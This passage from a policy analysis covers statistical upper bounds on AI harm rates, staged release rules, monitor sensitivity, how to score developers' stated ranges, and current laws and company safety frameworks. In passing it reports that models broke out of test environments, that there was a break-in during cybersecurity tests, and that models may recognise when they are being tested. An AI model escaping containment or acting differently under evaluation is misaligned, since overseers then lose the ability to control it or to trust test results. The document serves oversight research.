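The third stage would last 25 months at full use. With sensitivity $s$, each clean stage makes the next one $sH/3$ times as large, which is 50 times here.

A release can continue after the monitor detects a harm, but with a smaller next stage. If the monitor finds one harmful conversation in the first stage, the second stage shrinks from 50 million conversations to about 32 million. If it finds five, the second stage shrinks to about 14 million. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the monitor would find about 150 cases, and the second stage would be slightly smaller than the first.

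The limit of 300 is cautious. A model with a true rate of 6 in a million would cause 300 harms in the second stage, but it would have had only a 5% chance of a clean first stage. The expected number of harms in a 50-million stage is highest when the true rate is 2 in a million. A model with that rate has a 37% chance of a clean first stage and would then cause 100 harms, so the expected number is at most about 37. If the rate never changes, the chance that a model ever reaches a stage too large for it is also at most 5%, because it must pass every earlier stage first.

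This approach depends on several assumptions. The people in the first stage have to be a random sample of later users, since enthusiasts who volunteer may ask tamer questions, and attackers may put in little effort until a model is widely available. Changing the model between stages weakens the evidence. Harms have to become known before the regulator sets the next stage. The figure for the monitor's sensitivity also has to be right, because if the monitor catches 5% of harms instead of 50%, the second stage could bring 3,000 harms rather than 300. Finally, someone has to be able to cap the number of conversations, which nobody can do once a developer has published a model's weights.

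Even if all of this holds, the rule fails for harms where one event is too many. If the regulator accepts a 5% chance of a catastrophe in each stage, $H$ is 0.05 and the first stage is 167 conversations. A clean stage by itself supports a next stage less than 1% as large, so the regulator has to pool all the evidence, including the original tests. Even then, each stage can be only 0.8% larger than the last. Reaching 100 million conversations would take about 1,600 clean stages, each with up to a 5% chance of the catastrophe. For such harms, a regulator needs another kind of evidence, such as proof that a simple safeguard works without relying on the model.

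### What a stated range should contain

All three rules need a range that outsiders can check. Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries, which a developer would fill in for each kind of harm. The first entries are the harm, the threat the test represents, and the test method. The developer then gives the exact number of independent trials and harmful results, how many answers it sampled per prompt, and how similar those answers are. It also reports two upper bounds, one that treats the trials as independent and one that allows for clustering. For a red team, the developer adds how often the team breaks models known to be dangerous and how often it breaks acceptable ones.

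In the entries about the decision, the developer states the loss ratio $L$ and the starting odds $O_0$, so that critics can substitute their own values. It also states the strongest claim the test supports. For a harm rate of one in 10,000, a clean run of 520 prompts supports only an upper bound of one in 174, and Kaur thinks the developer should publish that bound instead of reporting that it saw no harmful outputs. If a harm may be too rare for any feasible test, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

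The developer already has most of this information, so the template would take little work to fill in. But it has no entry for the grader's detection sensitivity, although Kaur recognises how much detection matters, and none for the dates or amount of use that the range covers. It usefully covers how far the test inputs are from each part of real use, but a regulator also needs the linking assumption that turns a test result into a bound on deployment risk.

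With those additions, an entry for the running example might read as follows. The model gave no dangerous dosage advice in 10,000 test conversations (1,000 scenarios, run ten times each). The developer assumes a correlation of 0.1 within scenarios and a grader sensitivity of 80%, which puts the upper bound on the test distribution at about 0.054%. It also assumes that no kind of request will be more than twice as common in use as in the tests, which raises the bound to about 0.11%, or 110,000 harmful conversations a month. The range applies to this version of the model for three months. A reader who thinks a factor of two is too optimistic can use a factor of ten instead, which raises the bound to 540,000 a month.

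### Scoring ranges after release

Kaur also wants developers to register the harms, sampling plan and decision criteria before they decide on a release. If they register their ranges too, a regulator can score them once real rates are available. The score has to penalise both a bound that proves too low and one that is needlessly high. A standard choice for a 95% upper bound $u$ and an observed rate $x$ is

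$$\text{penalty}=\ln u+20\,\max(0,\ \ln x-\ln u).$$

Raising $\ln u$ slightly always adds the same amount to the penalty, but it also subtracts 20 times that amount if the observed rate turns out to be above the bound. The two effects balance when the developer thinks the observed rate has a one in 20 chance of exceeding the bound. A developer therefore minimizes its expected penalty by stating the bound it believes has a 95% chance of holding.

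OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how this would work. Suppose the company had multiplied every forecast by the same factor to get its upper bounds. Excluding the part that depends only on the forecasts, the penalty for a factor of two would have been about 4.3 points per category, because five observed rates were above those bounds. A factor of 100 would have covered every rate, but the penalty would have been 4.6. For any factor from 3.5 to about 21, it would have been 3.0. The company couldn't have known this in advance, but after a few rounds of scoring it would know roughly how wide to make its ranges.

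Regulators can score stated ranges against outcomes only for harms common enough to count. A developer that puts the chance of helping to start a pandemic at one in a billion will probably never receive an informative score. The grader also has to stay the same between the forecast and the outcome. An outside body could hold some of the labelled examples to check what the grader misses.

### Incentives and the burden of proof

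Without scoring, a narrow range benefits a developer by getting its model to market sooner. The developer can produce one without lying, by choosing a convenient linking assumption, leaving a difficult harm off the list, or shopping for a favorable assessor. If five assessors each test a separate sample and the developer publishes only the lowest of their 95% bounds, the chance that the published bound is too low can reach 23%. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick, and proposes a body to provide accreditation and funding.

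Outside testers are under pressure too. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who reports a wide range may not get access to the next model.

Regulators and some developers have reasons to prefer ranges that are too wide. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed but seldom for benefits it delayed. A developer that fears lawsuits may prefer a range so wide that no outcome could contradict it. A good reason to tie the size of a release to the range's upper bound is that such a developer would then have to accept a smaller release.

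When the range includes the limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 3 in a million, its 10,000 clean tests aren't enough. If the regulator has to show that the rate is above the limit, the developer can release the model, because the lower bound after a clean test is zero. A model that does harm 1,000 times a month, more than three times the limit, would pass the second standard 90% of the time.

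Putting the burden of proof on the regulator also discourages testing. One harmful result in 10,000 conversations would raise the 95% lower bound to about 5 in a million and block the release, while a developer that ran no tests could not be blocked. If the developer bears the burden, each further test without a harmful result brings it closer to release. That seems clearly better for serious harms. For mild ones, the delays may do more harm than they prevent, and the staged rule is a reasonable compromise because the developer has to prove more only as it asks for more users.

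### What current laws and company policies ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an honest range. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. Signatories must also decide what level of risk they would accept and keep a safety margin below it. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, for capabilities the tests missed, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Scored forecasts would be a natural way to measure that accuracy. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and it accepts purely qualitative estimates. It also calls for independent outside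 evaluators, with exceptions.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Under the law, developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law sets a numerical margin. Fining developers for breaking their own promises may discourage precise ones, since it is much easier to catch a company breaking a promised upper bound of 3 in a million than a promise of "acceptable" risk.

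The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board-level review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the White House describes the controls as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but the accord doesn't commit anyone to estimating a harm rate.

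The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company runs a monitor without measuring the monitor's sensitivity, and no one could calculate a bound from that report. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

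A separate executive order from June 2026 created a process for the government to examine models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the secrecy of the resulting framework. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that the government has no authority to approve or block a release. Officials may learn a good deal in 30 days, but without the power to stop a release, they can't apply a decision rule to it.

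Companies' frameworks contain little about uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its promise. The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and companies have since revised their policies.

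SaferAI's method for judging frameworks pairs two kinds of threshold. When a measure of risk passes one level, a measure of the safeguards has to pass another, with a margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Stated ranges would fit this structure well because they provide a margin, while using the best estimate for both measures leaves none. Safeguards should become mandatory when the upper end of the range for capability reaches the danger level, and they should count as adequate only when the lower end of the range for their effectiveness is high enough.

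Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in detail. But Kaur finds that its Responsible Scaling Policy addresses whether safe behaviour carries over to new kinds of prompt more directly than whether the sample is large enough or resembles real use. Kaur finds the same of the testing programmes of METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a stated use. They usually rest on claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Each claim needs its own range, and a developer that multiplies the ranges has to defend the assumption that the claims fail independently. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if its stated confidence is higher than all its evidence together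 could support, but isn't sure the idea would work for real cases, which mix numbers with qualitative reasoning.

### How much time and access testers get

Regulators who want narrower ranges from outside testers will have to get those testers more time. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had only days with a new model, down from weeks. Many share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. If a tester can run 1,000 conversations a day, a clean test gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 after five days and 1.5 in 10,000 after 20 days. Under the staged rule with 300 tolerated harms, the first stage would be 500,000 conversations after the five-day test and two million after the 20-day test, so a developer that wanted a quick start would have a reason to let testers in early.

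Large samples are harder to get in capability tests, because good elicitation takes repeated attempts and some materials are very expensive. One evaluation company told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1–2 million. If a model exploited none of them, the upper bound on its success rate would still be 14%.

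Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before release. The incidents of 2026 support this view. A staged rule should therefore start with the developer's own use, with the same limits and monitoring.

More access doesn't guarantee a better range. Leading companies have promised to open their operations to outside evaluators, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful. An auditor who can interview every engineer but runs only 200 independent prompts still has an upper bound of 1.5%. Access helps most when it lets the auditor replace an assumption with a measurement. An auditor with recent conversation logs can check how closely the tests resemble real use, and one who can plant known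 cases in the traffic can measure a monitor's sensitivity. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need access to a model's internals, because the model may recognise the test.

Outsiders can't yet do much of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke out of test environments. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gave the companies credit for reporting it but pointed out that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. A regulator who receives a range from a developer can't verify it either, unless someone independent can rerun part of the test.

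### The objection that numbers invite false precision

Critics of numerical thresholds fear that an official number will look more certain than it is, and that developers will try to improve the number instead of reducing the danger. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) object that oversight relies on benchmarks that don't capture how models "perform for the test". They would rather govern through inquiry. Similar worries come up in the dispute over whether to put numbers on catastrophic risks at all.

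The objection is strongest against a single pass mark. Under the threshold rule, a developer with an upper bound of 3.1 in a million has to wait while one with 2.9 can release to everyone, although no test can distinguish the two models. A small change in the assumed correlation between prompts would reverse the decision, so the developer has a strong incentive to argue for that change. Under the staged rule, the developer has little reason to argue because the same difference changes the size of the next stage by only about 7%.

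A range also makes weak evidence easier to see than a verdict does. "The model passed our safety evaluation" sounds firm, but "between zero and 110,000 harmful conversations a month, if no kind of request is more than twice as common as in our tests" shows how little the developer knows and which assumption to question. If a bound depends on a guess about future users, the developer should report it to one significant figure at most. If nobody can defend any assumption linking the test results to deployment, the developer should leave the deployment bound blank.

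Even a carefully stated range can't cover a harm that nobody thought to measure, so Gasser and colleagues are right that regulators need to investigate as well as count. An inspector with the power to demand transcripts after an incident like the Mythos 5 break-in could find unlisted harms, which developers could then start to measure.
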